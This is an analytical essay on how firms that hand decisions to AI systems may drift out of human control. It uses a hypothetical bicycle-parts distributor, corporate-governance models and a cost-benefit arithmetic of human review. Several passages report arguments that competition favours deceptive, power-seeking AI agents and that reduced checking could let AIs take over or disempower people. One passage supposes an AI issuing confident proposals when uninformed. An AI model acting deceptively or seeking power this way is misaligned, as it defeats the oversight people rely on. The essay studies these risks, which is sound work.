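# When a firm that adopts AI stops being run by people

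## What it means for people to run a firm

People run a firm, in the ordinary sense, when they make its important decisions or effectively control how those decisions turn out. This is separate from owning it. A company can belong entirely to people, have people on its board and employ human managers while an AI system works out what to buy, what to charge and whom to hire. Today such a system is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write and follow instructions. Some AI systems only analyse or advise, while others, which developers call agents, carry out long pieces of work by themselves. A firm that adopts such systems step by step may reach a point where its managers still have the right to decide but no longer control the outcome. People would then run the firm in name only, though it is hard to say where that point lies.

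A hypothetical family-owned company in Ireland buys bicycle parts from manufacturers and sells them to repair shops. Its managers order stock, set prices, hire staff and draw up a yearly budget. Over a few years, they hand all of these tasks to an AI system in four stages.

In stage 1 the AI system analyses and a manager decides. For example, the purchasing manager asks for a forecast of demand for inner tubes, reads it, and picks the quantity and the supplier, sometimes against the forecast. In stage 2 the AI system draws up the order, and the manager studies each proposal, rings the supplier if something looks odd, and may reduce or reject the order. In stage 3 the proposals arrive in batches. The manager might see a list of two hundred orders, price changes and shortlisted job applicants, each with a line of explanation, open six of them, and approve them all with one button. In stage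 4 the AI system sends orders, changes prices, rejects applicants and moves money between budget lines without asking for approval, and the manager reads a weekly report.

Throughout these stages, the family keeps its shares, the same directors meet and the managing director keeps the title, so the official register lists the same names in the same posts. But it would be hard to say that the same people decided both the first-stage and last-stage orders for inner tubes.

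### Owners, directors and managers

A company's owners are its shareholders. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, call them "residual claimants" because they have a right to whatever money remains once the company has paid everyone with a fixed claim, and they bear the risk that little remains. That right does not include running the business. Under Ireland's *Companies Act 2014*, the directors manage the company. Shareholders can give them directions by special resolution, which needs a three-quarters majority, but a direction does not undo what the directors have already validly done. Britain's *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, the default rules for small companies there, set out much the same arrangement.

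The directors in turn may pass any of their powers on to people or committees of their choosing, and they may appoint one of themselves as managing director. The same Act lets them share powers with the managing director or give up powers to the managing director for as long as the grant lasts, and they can amend or revoke the grant. The managers below the managing director are employees who run purchasing, sales or the warehouse. But the Act does not allow a company or other body to be a director, and any attempt to appoint one is void, so the family could not give the supplier of its AI system a seat on the board.

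Ownership and control therefore separated long before firms used software. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means documented the split in large corporations in 1932, and Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, call it a central feature of modern capitalism. In many small firms, by contrast, a few people hold most of the knowledge that matters, and Fama and Jensen argue that it is then efficient for those people to propose decisions, approve them and own the shares. Relatives make good co-owners in such a firm because they deal with one another over many years and can monitor one another. The distributor begins as a firm of this kind. It is a hard case because control can move away from its owners even though they are closely involved in its decisions.

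### The four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen asked why organisations survive when the people who make the decisions do not bear most of the gains and losses. Part of their answer was to split decisions into four steps. *Initiation* is coming up with a proposal, such as an order for 6,000 inner tubes from a particular factory. *Ratification* is choosing which proposals go ahead. *Implementation* is carrying them out, and *monitoring* is measuring how well the people responsible did and rewarding them accordingly. The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, so Fama and Jensen group these steps as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control.

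They argue that a firm whose managers own little of it survives by separating management from control, so that nobody has exclusive rights over both for the same decision. The clearest example is the board of directors, which may never propose anything but can hire, fire and pay the top managers, and which ratifies and monitors the major decisions. Likewise, each level of managers approves and checks what the level below proposes.

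Set against these steps, the distributor's four stages look like this.

| Stage | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI analyses | Manager, with AI analysis | Manager | Staff | Manager |
| 2. AI proposes | AI system | Manager, one proposal at a time | Staff | Manager |
| 3. Batch approval | AI system | Manager, two hundred at a time | AI system | Manager, partly from AI summaries |
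| 4. AI acts | AI system | No separate step; a standing permission | AI system | Manager, from AI reports |

Initiation passes to the AI system between the first stage and the second. From then on the managers hold only decision control, so the purchasing manager's position is roughly that of a board overseeing a chief executive. The ratification column hardly changes between the second stage and the third, because the same manager has the same power over the same orders and only the attention given to each order differs. Fama and Jensen's scheme records who has the right to ratify, so on its own it cannot distinguish a manager who studies every order from one who approves orders by pressing a button on Monday morning.

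Fama and Jensen did not think the right alone was enough. They write that a board is effective only if it limits the discretion of individual top managers, and for that it needs information from sources other than the manager under review. They expected boards to include several top managers and to hear from people lower down about how the top ones were doing. The distributor's managers have similar sources as long as the warehouse foreman and the sales staff still know the suppliers and customers. By the last stage, the system that placed the orders also produces the weekly report, and the managers have nobody to ask about it unless someone else at the firm still follows purchasing closely.

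The more recent *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that a user can take towards an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, much as the distributor's manager does at first. The approver deals with the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature on something consequential. The observer can watch the agent's logs and switch it off but cannot steer it in any other way. The distributor's manager never quite becomes an observer in this strict sense, because the manager could still rewrite the system's instructions after reading the weekly report.

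Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action. The distributor could therefore use identical software in all four stages and change only the manager's job. Feng and colleagues also list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role, and note that if an agent needs only a simple approval to act, the risk is much the same as if it needed none.

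### What AI systems do inside firms in late 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how use is measured. The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, and its national rate was 19.8% in early May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the Bureau's survey results up to early October and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and between 21% and 24% for size classes below fifty. Counting payments gives a higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service as of September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Wholesalers such as the distributor report less use than average, according to the trade journal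 Modern Distribution Management in *Census*.

Most of these firms make limited use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, using a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. People actively used AI in 69% of the firms, but the executives averaged an hour and a half with it a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These answers, from the start of 2026 or earlier, suggest that a great many firms are in the distributor's first stage. They cannot establish this, because a company where the AI system drafts a forecast and one where it places every order would both answer yes to the Census question.

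In supply chains, agents already do part of the distributor's work. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes systems that spot unusual demand, watch for disruptions, flag risky suppliers, draw up plans and choose actions within limits that people set in advance. It treats authority as a continuum, with approval steps, intervention points and monitoring as different forms of oversight. Michael Ioffe, chief executive of the software firm Arist, predicts that agents will soon recommend major decisions, including layoffs, while executives make the final call (Sataua, *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off*, 2026). The startup Skyfall AI wants to go further by buying a company and giving an AI real authority over it, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

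The companies that build the most advanced AI have gone furthest in adopting it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, tracks how these companies delegate their own research to agents. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to its codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about fifty. People still set the broad direction and make the big go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

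The companies reported these figures voluntarily, and Pistillo and colleagues collected them to warn policymakers. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the AI companies gave up implementation first and then much of the monitoring, but they still ratify the largest decisions themselves. The distributor gives up initiation first. Because firms give up the four steps in different orders, counting the steps their people still perform isn't enough to tell how far control has moved.

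### Two first reactions

Many people who hear about the distributor will say that nothing unusual has happened. The family never chose inner tubes. It left that to the board, which left it to the managing director, who left it to the purchasing manager. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains why companies work this way. A manager under orders to buy materials at a fixed price would miss the chance to save money when the market fell, so the owners give the manager discretion. On this view the AI system is one more delegate, and a managing director who reads reports and steps in when something goes wrong is doing what the heads of large companies have always done. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) formalises this idea, treating AI as an organisational actor whose authority the firm keeps adjusting as it learns how the system performs. The view assumes,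 as *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in decision support, puts it, that the organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them.

The opposite reaction, that someone or something else is now in charge, finds support in the same literature. *Behavioural feasible set* also warns that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. In Fagan's view, a corporate manager under heavy automation starts to resemble a trustee, who protects property, more than a director, who exercises business judgement. He adds that no corporation has yet done away with managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways nobody can fully foresee.

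A version of this disagreement reached the news in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a clash among AI executives over whether people should one day step aside for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, saw in his reply two questions that the industry finds increasingly hard to separate: whether machines should govern people, and whether they should do more of the work and decision-making that people do now. Inside a firm, a machine can do both at once. When the distributor's AI system rejects an applicant for a warehouse job, it does part of the manager's work and also makes a decision about somebody's livelihood.

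The dispute is partly about what makes a delegate safe to trust. In Fama and Jensen's account, managers watch one another partly because they have careers to protect, and outside directors take care because a scandal would ruin their reputation. An AI system has no career, but those who see ordinary delegation can answer that its vendor has a reputation to lose, and that the distributor can test the software by replaying a thousand old orders through it, a test no purchasing manager would accept. The law does not settle the dispute either. The Irish provision on delegation refers to a "person or persons", so on its wording the AI system looks more like the managing director's tool than a delegate. That reading leaves every decision with the managing director, including the 194 items in Monday's batch that nobody opened. One camp thinks it is enough that the manager could have opened any of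 them, while the other asks whether the manager would have understood enough to object.

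## Why competition may lead firms to hand decisions to AI

The distributor's purchasing manager could keep opening every item in Monday's batch, since neither the software nor Irish company law prevents it. Several writers on AI argue that competition would eventually make the manager stop, even if the manager knew exactly what the firm was giving up.

Suppose the distributor has a rival in Cork that sells the same inner tubes to the same repair shops. Both firms use AI systems to propose orders, and the proposals become about as good as an experienced buyer's, at a fraction of the price. The buyers now mostly check the proposals, which adds to the wage bill and delays orders. The rival cuts back on checking, so it saves wages and restocks a day sooner. Repair shops switch to the rival for its lower prices and faster deliveries. The distributor's manager may think the rival reckless, but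 keeping the checks doesn't slow the rival down, and the distributor loses customers until the manager cuts back too or the firm closes.

The argument has four premises:

- AI decisions become better than people's, or nearly as good and much cheaper.
- Human review costs time and money.
- Markets reward firms that save on review.
- A manager who abstains alone loses business.

Competition could lead firms to hand decisions to AI even if the AI system wants nothing and the managers are not lazy. Any one of the argument's premises could be false while the others are true.

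### Who makes the argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) describes a hypothetical in which companies gradually stop checking an AI's work. Overseers inspect it carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, companies drop the oversight "in the name of efficiency". They also give less detailed instructions. After a year of giving its AI detailed briefs for targeted advertisements, for example, a company finds it quicker to ask for a new campaign modelled on past successes. The AI needs wider powers for such open-ended tasks, so companies let it spend their money, direct other AIs, and hire or fire staff. Companies that resist these changes lose out to competitors that accept them.

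Hendrycks also expects the most successful AI agents to end up deceptive and power-seeking. Natural selection operates wherever competing things vary, pass on their traits and succeed unequally, and he argues that AI agents meet these conditions because firms give them different goals and limits. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and other firms will copy it. This prediction goes well beyond the four premises because it requires cutting corners to remain profitable after fines and lost customers. The distributor's managers could stop deciding anything even if the AI system that took over purchasing were completely honest.

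Later versions of the argument depend less on what the AI is like. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that corporations will face pressure to replace people with AIs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that companies that don't let AI guide their decisions will fall behind those that do, and that once AI-managed operations set the pace of competition, a firm will need still more AI to keep up.

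In *What we're doing here*, the first post of a blog she started in 2023 with the journalist Kelsey Piper, Ajeya Cotra set out to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions, which she calls the "obsolescence regime". She worries less about the burden of checking AI's decisions than about whether people will be able to check them. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that year, she compared humanity to an eight-year-old heir to an enormous fortune, who has to depend on adults whose competence and honesty the child cannot judge. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described the choice facing AI companies that use AI in their own safety work. If their staff check everything, the work slows down, but if they check less, they may give the AIs the power to take over.

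Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives the most detailed picture of an economy in which AI has taken over companies' decisions. In its "production web" scenario, software firms sell a management assistant that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them. Companies that don't automate their decisions begin to fall behind, and the mostly automated ones trade increasingly with one another because they close deals faster. Their boards still exist, but the members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live.

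Critch tells the story three times, changing who automates first. In one version AI replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. The post's main point is that the outcome is the same each time. Competitive pressure keeps replacing slower ways of producing with faster ones, whichever firm or AI takes the next step, much as a group walking to a restaurant keeps going if one person wanders off. Making one company's AI safe, or persuading one company not to automate, would therefore not be enough.

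One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders would be just as automated and just as fast, and would still pay its profits to people. Fast trading does not explain why those payments would stop. One possible answer is that the meetings at which owners tell the system what they want slow the company down. A board that questions its automated chief executive every week will get decisions closer to those it would have made itself, but its company will move more slowly than a rival whose board meets once a year. Each board might prefer that all of them keep the weekly meeting, yet each has a reason to drop its own. Shareholders would then go on receiving dividends while the company drifts away from what they would have chosen. This outcome is more modest than Critch's, but it still raises the question of who runs the firm.

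David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of several researchers who warn of a "gradual disempowerment" of people, expects attitudes to change as well as costs. He told 80,000 Hours that employers already refuse to hire twelve-year-olds, however low the wage, and that involving people in important decisions will seem irresponsible once machines are the better alternative. The wider worry is that institutions respond to people largely because they need them, so a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

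These writers also propose different remedies. Hendrycks wants developers to design AI systems' motivations carefully and constrain their actions, and he wants institutions that encourage cooperation. Critch thinks work on individual systems has to be combined with reducing competitive pressure, so that firms can slow down together. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees AI as a faster, smarter and cheaper alternative to people and wants governments to cap the computing power used for it. Companies would then build powerful tools that remain under human control, and would not sell software that makes a firm's managers redundant.

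### The arithmetic of review

Whether a firm saves money by not checking depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer stops (the catch rate), how much an uncaught error costs, and how much a check costs. Checking a proposal pays only if

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of checking.

Suppose a bad order costs the distributor an average of 2,000 euros in unsold stock or missed sales. The purchasing manager stops 60% of bad orders, and each check takes 20 euros' worth of time. If 5% of the software's proposals are bad, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 2,000 = 60 euros, three times what it costs. If the software improves until only 1% are bad, a check prevents an average loss of 12 euros but still costs 20. The table applies this calculation to a firm that makes 100,000 such decisions a year.

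| Share of proposals that are wrong | Loss prevented per check | Net result per check | Net result over 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 euros | +40 euros | +4,000,000 euros |
| 2% | 24 euros | +4 euros | +400,000 euros |
| 1% | 12 euros | −8 euros | −800,000 euros |
| 0.5% | 6 euros | −14 euros | −1,400,000 euros |

At a 1% error rate, the firm that still checks every order is 800,000 euros a year worse off than a rival that checks none. The rival saves 2 million euros on checking but loses an extra 1.2 million euros to errors, because it lets through all 1,000 bad orders instead of 400. Checking costs more than it saves when the error rate falls below one in sixty. The manager is as good at finding errors as before, but there are fewer to find.

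The calculation overstates the value of review because people also reject good proposals. If the manager wrongly rejects one good order in a hundred, and each mistake costs 500 euros, the average value of a check falls by another 5 euros. If the system is reliable enough, blocking good orders could cost more than stopping bad ones saves, and review would then lose money even if the manager worked for free. Duvenaud's prediction becomes plausible in this situation, and a board might reasonably ask why anyone was still interfering.

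However, a firm can check only some of its orders. If the distributor could pick out a tenth of the orders that contained 70% of the errors, 7% of that group would be bad, and each check would prevent an average loss of 84 euros. Checking only those 10,000 orders would leave the firm 640,000 euros a year better off than checking none. We should therefore expect selective review, in which people look at the unusual cases and never see the other 90,000. But the cheapest way to choose the unusual cases is to have the AI system do it.

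Whether a human check is worthwhile depends on the stakes as much as on the AI's reliability. At a 1% error rate and the same catch rate, a 20-euro check pays for itself whenever an error would cost more than about 3,300 euros. A plan for a 3-million-euro warehouse could justify weeks of a director's attention. This fits what Pistillo and colleagues found at the leading AI companies, where people keep the largest decisions but read hardly any of the transcripts that monitors flag. If the premises hold, people would first stop making the small, frequent decisions. These may shape a firm's character more than its warehouses do, since together they determine which suppliers it uses, which customers get discounts and who gets a job.

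The calculation also omits harm to outsiders. Suppose each bad decision costs the distributor 2,000 euros and costs other people, such as a rejected applicant or a repair shop that paid too much, another 3,000. At a 1% error rate, each check then costs 20 euros and prevents 30 euros of harm on average. The firm and outsiders together gain a million euros a year from checking, but the firm, which pays for the checks, still loses 800,000.

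Rare disasters create a similar gap even when the harm falls on the firm itself. Suppose one order in a million brings in faulty brakes that lead to 20 million euros in claims, and checks catch these orders as often as they catch ordinary errors. At a 1% error rate, this raises the value of each check by 12 euros to 24, which makes checking worthwhile again. But if the whole company is worth only 5 million, its owners cannot lose more than that, because limited liability protects the rest of their property. For them the faulty brakes add only 3 euros, for a total of 15, so they do better by not checking. At 100,000 orders a year, a firm that doesn't check has about a 60% chance of going five years without such a disaster, and during that time its accounts would look better than those of a rival that checks.

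### Where the premises can fail

The premise that AI decisions become better or cheaper is easiest to support where someone can measure the result. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Diya Jolly of the accounting software company Xero told a technology conference in June 2026 that a company can test an agent and let it go far on tasks with a clear answer, but that it is very hard to take people out of tasks that require judgement. The results of the distributor's inner tube decisions are fairly easy to measure, because the firm knows within a few months how many it sold. Hiring is harder to measure because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done. The error rate in the formula is then a guess, and a firm that believes its rate is 1% may have a rate of 5%.

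A firm that stops checking AI decisions also stops collecting the evidence that justified stopping. Random checks could supply some of that evidence. Checking 2,000 orders a year at 20 euros each would cost the distributor 40,000 euros, and at a 1% error rate the manager should find about twelve bad ones. That is enough to notice a sharp rise in errors, though not a small one. Oreskovic reports that Anthony Moisant of the job site Indeed similarly recommends constantly comparing the results of AI processes with the results the company wants.

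The cost of review depends partly on law. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and its preamble gives online recruiting as an example. Such rules bind the rival in Cork too, and if every distributor must pay for human review of job applications, none loses customers by doing so. Liability also encourages review when it makes uncaught errors more expensive to the firm, as with the faulty brakes, though insuring against a claim is sometimes cheaper than preventing one. Regulation and liability may each produce only the minimum review that a court or regulator accepts, and the effect of that minimum depends on how closely people check in practice.

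Customers may also pay for human judgement. Some repair shops would rather buy from a firm where they can call a buyer who knows which factory's tubes split in cold weather. If an average order is worth 1,000 euros, a 2% higher price would cover a human check that costs 20 euros. It is uncertain whether enough shops would pay this, because they cannot tell whether a person checked their order, and a rival can claim that people review its orders even if they do not.

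Markets also don't remove every firm that is less than perfectly efficient. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive by making positive profits, even if they don't make the highest possible profits. In 1964 Sidney Winter examined the conditions under which selection would favour the most profitable ways of working. Firms that use them must keep doing so and must grow at the expense of other firms. An efficient firm that pays out its gains as dividends and never expands puts little pressure on its competitors.

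If the distributor sells 80 million euros of parts a year and earns a profit of 3.2 million, full checking at a 1% error rate costs it a quarter of that profit. The family could accept the lower profit, as many families do to keep a business in their home town. Outside shareholders might be less willing to. The family has less room to do this if the Cork firm passes its savings on to customers, because the distributor then has to match the lower prices as well as pay for the checks. Critch also acknowledges that competition takes different forms in different industries, and that industries have in the past raced to the top on safety standards as well as to the bottom.

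The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species. It holds that people can and should remain in control of AI without drastic new policies, which is both a prediction and a recommendation. In firms, the prediction could fail even if managers accept the recommendation. Almost every manager might agree that people should stay in control and still stop checking orders if checking cost a quarter of the profit. Rebutting the competitive argument requires one of its premises to fail in practice, for instance because customers, courts and insurers make careless delegation expensive.

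### Whether firms that delegate more do better

There is little evidence so far that firms are gaining an advantage over competitors by handing decisions to AI, as they should be if competition were already forcing them to do it. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on productivity, which would be surprising if that pressure had been strong across the economy at the start of 2026.

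The survey is weaker evidence about delegation, however, because it covered the use of AI and could not show what happens when a firm lets an AI system place orders unsupervised. An average effect near zero could also hide large gains at a few firms. A few are enough for the argument, because the distributor could lose customers to a single rival in Cork.

Comparing the profits of firms that delegate with those of firms that don't would not show whether delegating raises profits, since well-run firms may be quicker to delegate and would have earned more anyway. AI companies, for example, have delegated more of their work than almost anyone, but they have also had the best access to the technology, and demand for AI would have made them grow in any case. A better test would be for a chain with many branches to choose at random which of them let the software order without approval, and then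 to compare profits, errors and complaints over several years. A six-month trial would almost certainly miss disasters such as faulty brakes.

Executives' accounts are less rigorous, but they show what managers believe they face. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the sports betting company DraftKings, told the same June conference that with agents talking directly to other agents, "we will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops". His firm handles trillions of transactions, and in terms of the formula, the cost of checking at that scale is too high whatever the error rate. Moisant described a similar problem at Indeed, which serves 645 million job seekers. Neither concluded that control was no longer necessary. Maybury wanted governance that could grow with the volume, and LaShonda Anderson-Williams of the software company Salesforce stressed the need for clear rules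 on where an AI may operate and who is responsible, particularly in health care. People would then set limits in advance instead of approving individual decisions.

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google in China, expects AI to change companies more radically than most chief executives do, according to *Why Kai-Fu Lee thinks companies need an AI boss* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026). The article's summary describes a "Darwinian choice" for those who want more than "AI theater". The phrase is close to Hendrycks's argument, but here it is advice to adopt AI faster. Such predictions can help create the pressure they describe. A chief executive who hears that rivals are about to hand decisions to AI may do so first, before losing any customers.

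### How a human-owned firm survives

The formula is the same for a firm owned entirely by one family and a rival with thousands of investors, and either can improve its result by changing how much its managers check. Competition therefore puts pressure on a practice inside the company, which the company can usually change long before it has to close. Alchian expected firms to make much of this adjustment by copying whatever seems to have worked for successful ones. The distributor's managers could copy the Cork firm without understanding why it was cheaper, by hiring somebody who had worked there or buying the same software with the same default settings.

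If the premises hold, most human-owned firms that survive will do so by moving through the distributor's four stages. They will hand over small, frequent decisions first and move more slowly where errors are expensive or the law requires a person. Some firms will close, and new ones will start with hardly any managers, but the typical firm will keep its name, shareholders and board. Its owners would have little reason to object, since the money saved on checking would become profit or allow lower prices that keep the firm in business. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that dependence on AI deepens with each gain in efficiency, so a family that later wanted its managers to decide again might find that they no longer could.

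## Who decides when one side proposes and the other approves

A manager who approves two hundred orders with one button could still reject any of them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right to decide formal authority. They explain how one party can hold it while another holds real authority, or effective control, even in a company staffed entirely by people. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. Someone who knows less than a subordinate, and whose aims are close enough to the subordinate's, often does best by agreeing.

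### Approving without knowing

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who searches for a project and proposes it. At the distributor, the principal is the purchasing manager and the agent is the AI system. Several possible orders look alike at first, and at least one would do real damage, so anyone who has learned nothing should order nothing. The decision then goes like this:

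1. The manager investigates and, with probability E, learns exactly what each order is worth. A higher E costs more effort, g(E), and each further bit of certainty costs more than the last.
2. The AI system learns the same facts with probability e, and proposes the order that best serves its own objective.
3. If the manager knows the facts, the manager picks the best order, worth B, whatever the system proposed.
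4. If only the AI system knows the facts, the manager approves its proposal unexamined. This is worth αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the system's preferred order serves the manager.
5. If neither knows, the distributor orders nothing.

The manager's expected payoff is therefore

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E).

An informed manager gets B, and an uninformed one who relies on the system gets eαB on average. Knowing is worth the difference, so the manager should keep investigating until a little more certainty costs exactly that much:

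(1 − αe)B = g′(E),

where g′(E) is the cost of the next small increase in E. Suppose B is 1, g(E) is E²/2 and α is 0.9. Then g′(E) is simply E, and the manager's best choice is E = 1 − 0.9e. The table takes the AI system's ability e as given.

| Chance that the AI system knows (e) | Chance that the manager knows (E) | Chance of approving unexamined | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 8% | 0.54 |
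| 0.6 | 0.46 | 32% | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 58% | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.87 |

The manager loses control because the AI system is good and its proposals are usually welcome, and the manager is better off as a result. Most of the gain is saved effort. The cost of investigating falls from 0.27 in the top row to 0.01 in the bottom one. If we read α as the chance that the system's favourite order is also the manager's, the chance of ending up with the best order for the firm, or one just as good, rises only from 80% to 88%. On the same reading, the manager unknowingly approves a worthless order about 8% of the time with the strongest system and less than 1% of the time with the weakest, but is still better off with the strongest.

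That conclusion depends on the manager being right about α. If the true value is 0.5 and the manager believes it is 0.9, the strongest system yields a payoff of only 0.54, no better than the weakest one. The manager would also be slow to notice the error, because only an informed manager can recognize a poor proposal, and this manager is informed about one time in seven.

Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that give subordinates real authority, including overload and urgency. If the manager must divide the same attention among ten kinds of decision, each as valuable as the purchase order, the best E for each falls to 0.0145 with the strongest system, and the manager approves 94% of proposals unexamined. When a product will soon be out of date, each day spent investigating a proposal loses sales, so the principal looks only briefly, or not at all if α is high enough.

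They also distinguish approving without knowing from choosing not to interfere. A superior may build a reputation for overruling only in important matters so that subordinates keep showing initiative, which also gives the subordinates more real authority. Suppose the manager reads an order for 5,800 inner tubes, thinks 6,000 would have been better, and approves it because the difference is small. The manager has knowingly given up authority over that order, and would have stopped a harmful one. A manager who never opened the order could not have stopped it, but the firm's records would show the same approval in both cases.

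Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, which for AI proposals is the override rate. In the example, it falls from 7.3% of proposals to about 1.5% as the system improves. But a manager who studied 73% of proposals from a system with an α of 0.98 would also overrule about 1.5%, despite being far more attentive. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate may hold back proposals that would fail, which lowers the count further without reducing the superior's control.

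### Where an AI system differs from a subordinate

In the original model, the agent's effort also depends on the principal. Agents enjoy private benefits from the projects they favour, such as perks, new skills or a chance to show their ability, and they search less if they expect to be overruled. Looser supervision therefore encourages initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that firms always do best to overload their managers somewhat, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere. The distributor's manager saves attention by leaving the AI system alone, but has little reason to do so to encourage initiative, since the software can search just as thoroughly whether or not anyone reads the result.

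Software effort can still vary, because computing power costs money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) treats computing power as the AI equivalent of effort and assumes that agents maximise what the user pays minus the cost of the work. The paper acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with the companies that supply them, and gives the example of changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that made it more frugal in deciding how much to devote to each task. At the distributor, e might then fall because the supplier was economising, without any change the manager could see.

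Although AI systems also lack careers and perks, α may not be close to 1. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, though their behaviour can still depart from what users want. The paper expects this to change once agents act for many people and organisations. Even without a hidden agenda, α falls if the distributor states its aims badly. For example, a system told never to run out of stock will order too many inner tubes. The system's supplier may also have limited what it will recommend, as *Behavioural feasible set* argues.

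A more serious mismatch is that Aghion and Tirole assume an uninformed agent admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas an AI system may produce a proposal that looks like all the others. Suppose the strongest system in the example does this on the 5% of occasions when it doesn't know, and each such order costs the firm 5. Approving proposals without checking them is then worth 0.605 on average instead of 0.855. A manager who knew this would raise E from 0.145 to 0.395, and the payoff would fall from 0.87 to 0.68. This happens even though the system is just as well informed as before, because the manager can no longer tell when it doesn't know.

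The model also treats the manager's knowledge as independent of the agent's. With E at 0.395, guesses get through about 3% of the time, because the manager catches the rest. If the manager investigates by reading the AI system's stock figures and summaries, a mistake in those figures will mislead both, and all the guesses could get through. The manager would work just as hard and still believe that four orders in ten had been properly checked.

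An uninformed manager can also use formal authority to demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify without effort or expense, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. In their account, a principal who doesn't know the best project can sometimes refuse to approve anything until the agent supplies hard information ruling out the harmful one. The distributor could require a signed quotation from the factory and a stock count from the warehouse foreman with each order. The manager would still not know whether 6,000 inner tubes was the best quantity, but would know that the factory existed and the shelves were not already full.

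### When the approver is an employee

The manager in these examples does all the work of finding a good order and receives its whole value. A salaried purchasing manager also does the work, but most of the value goes to the family. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this case. The firm in the paper has an employee who must work to learn which option is best and an AI system that sometimes learns it without extra effort. The firm decides which of them has the final say.

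Employees work harder when they have the final say, because what they find out is more likely to affect the decision. They work less hard the better the AI system is, and Athey and colleagues write that an employee without the final say is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". The lost effort can outweigh the benefit of the technology. In the simplest version of their model, a firm with no AI system earns 0.9 if the employee's preferred choice is worth 90% as much to the firm as its own preferred choice. If the firm gives the final say to a system that finds the best option 44% of the time, it earns 0.72. The system has to succeed about 89% of the time for the firm to earn 0.9 again. Athey and colleagues conclude that some firms would do best to choose a less reliable system than they could have, or one biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee keeps working to avoid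 them.

These results depend on how much less effort employees make as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues do not settle. They also find that a near-perfect system should replace the employee's judgement altogether, so in their model the distributor has a reason to keep people deciding only while the AI is mediocre.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) states the employee's choice as a single condition. Suppose its authors' decision-maker gains γ for being right, loses β for being wrong, and spends effort worth λ to work out an answer alone. This person accepts the AI's advice whenever

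P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ/(γ + β).

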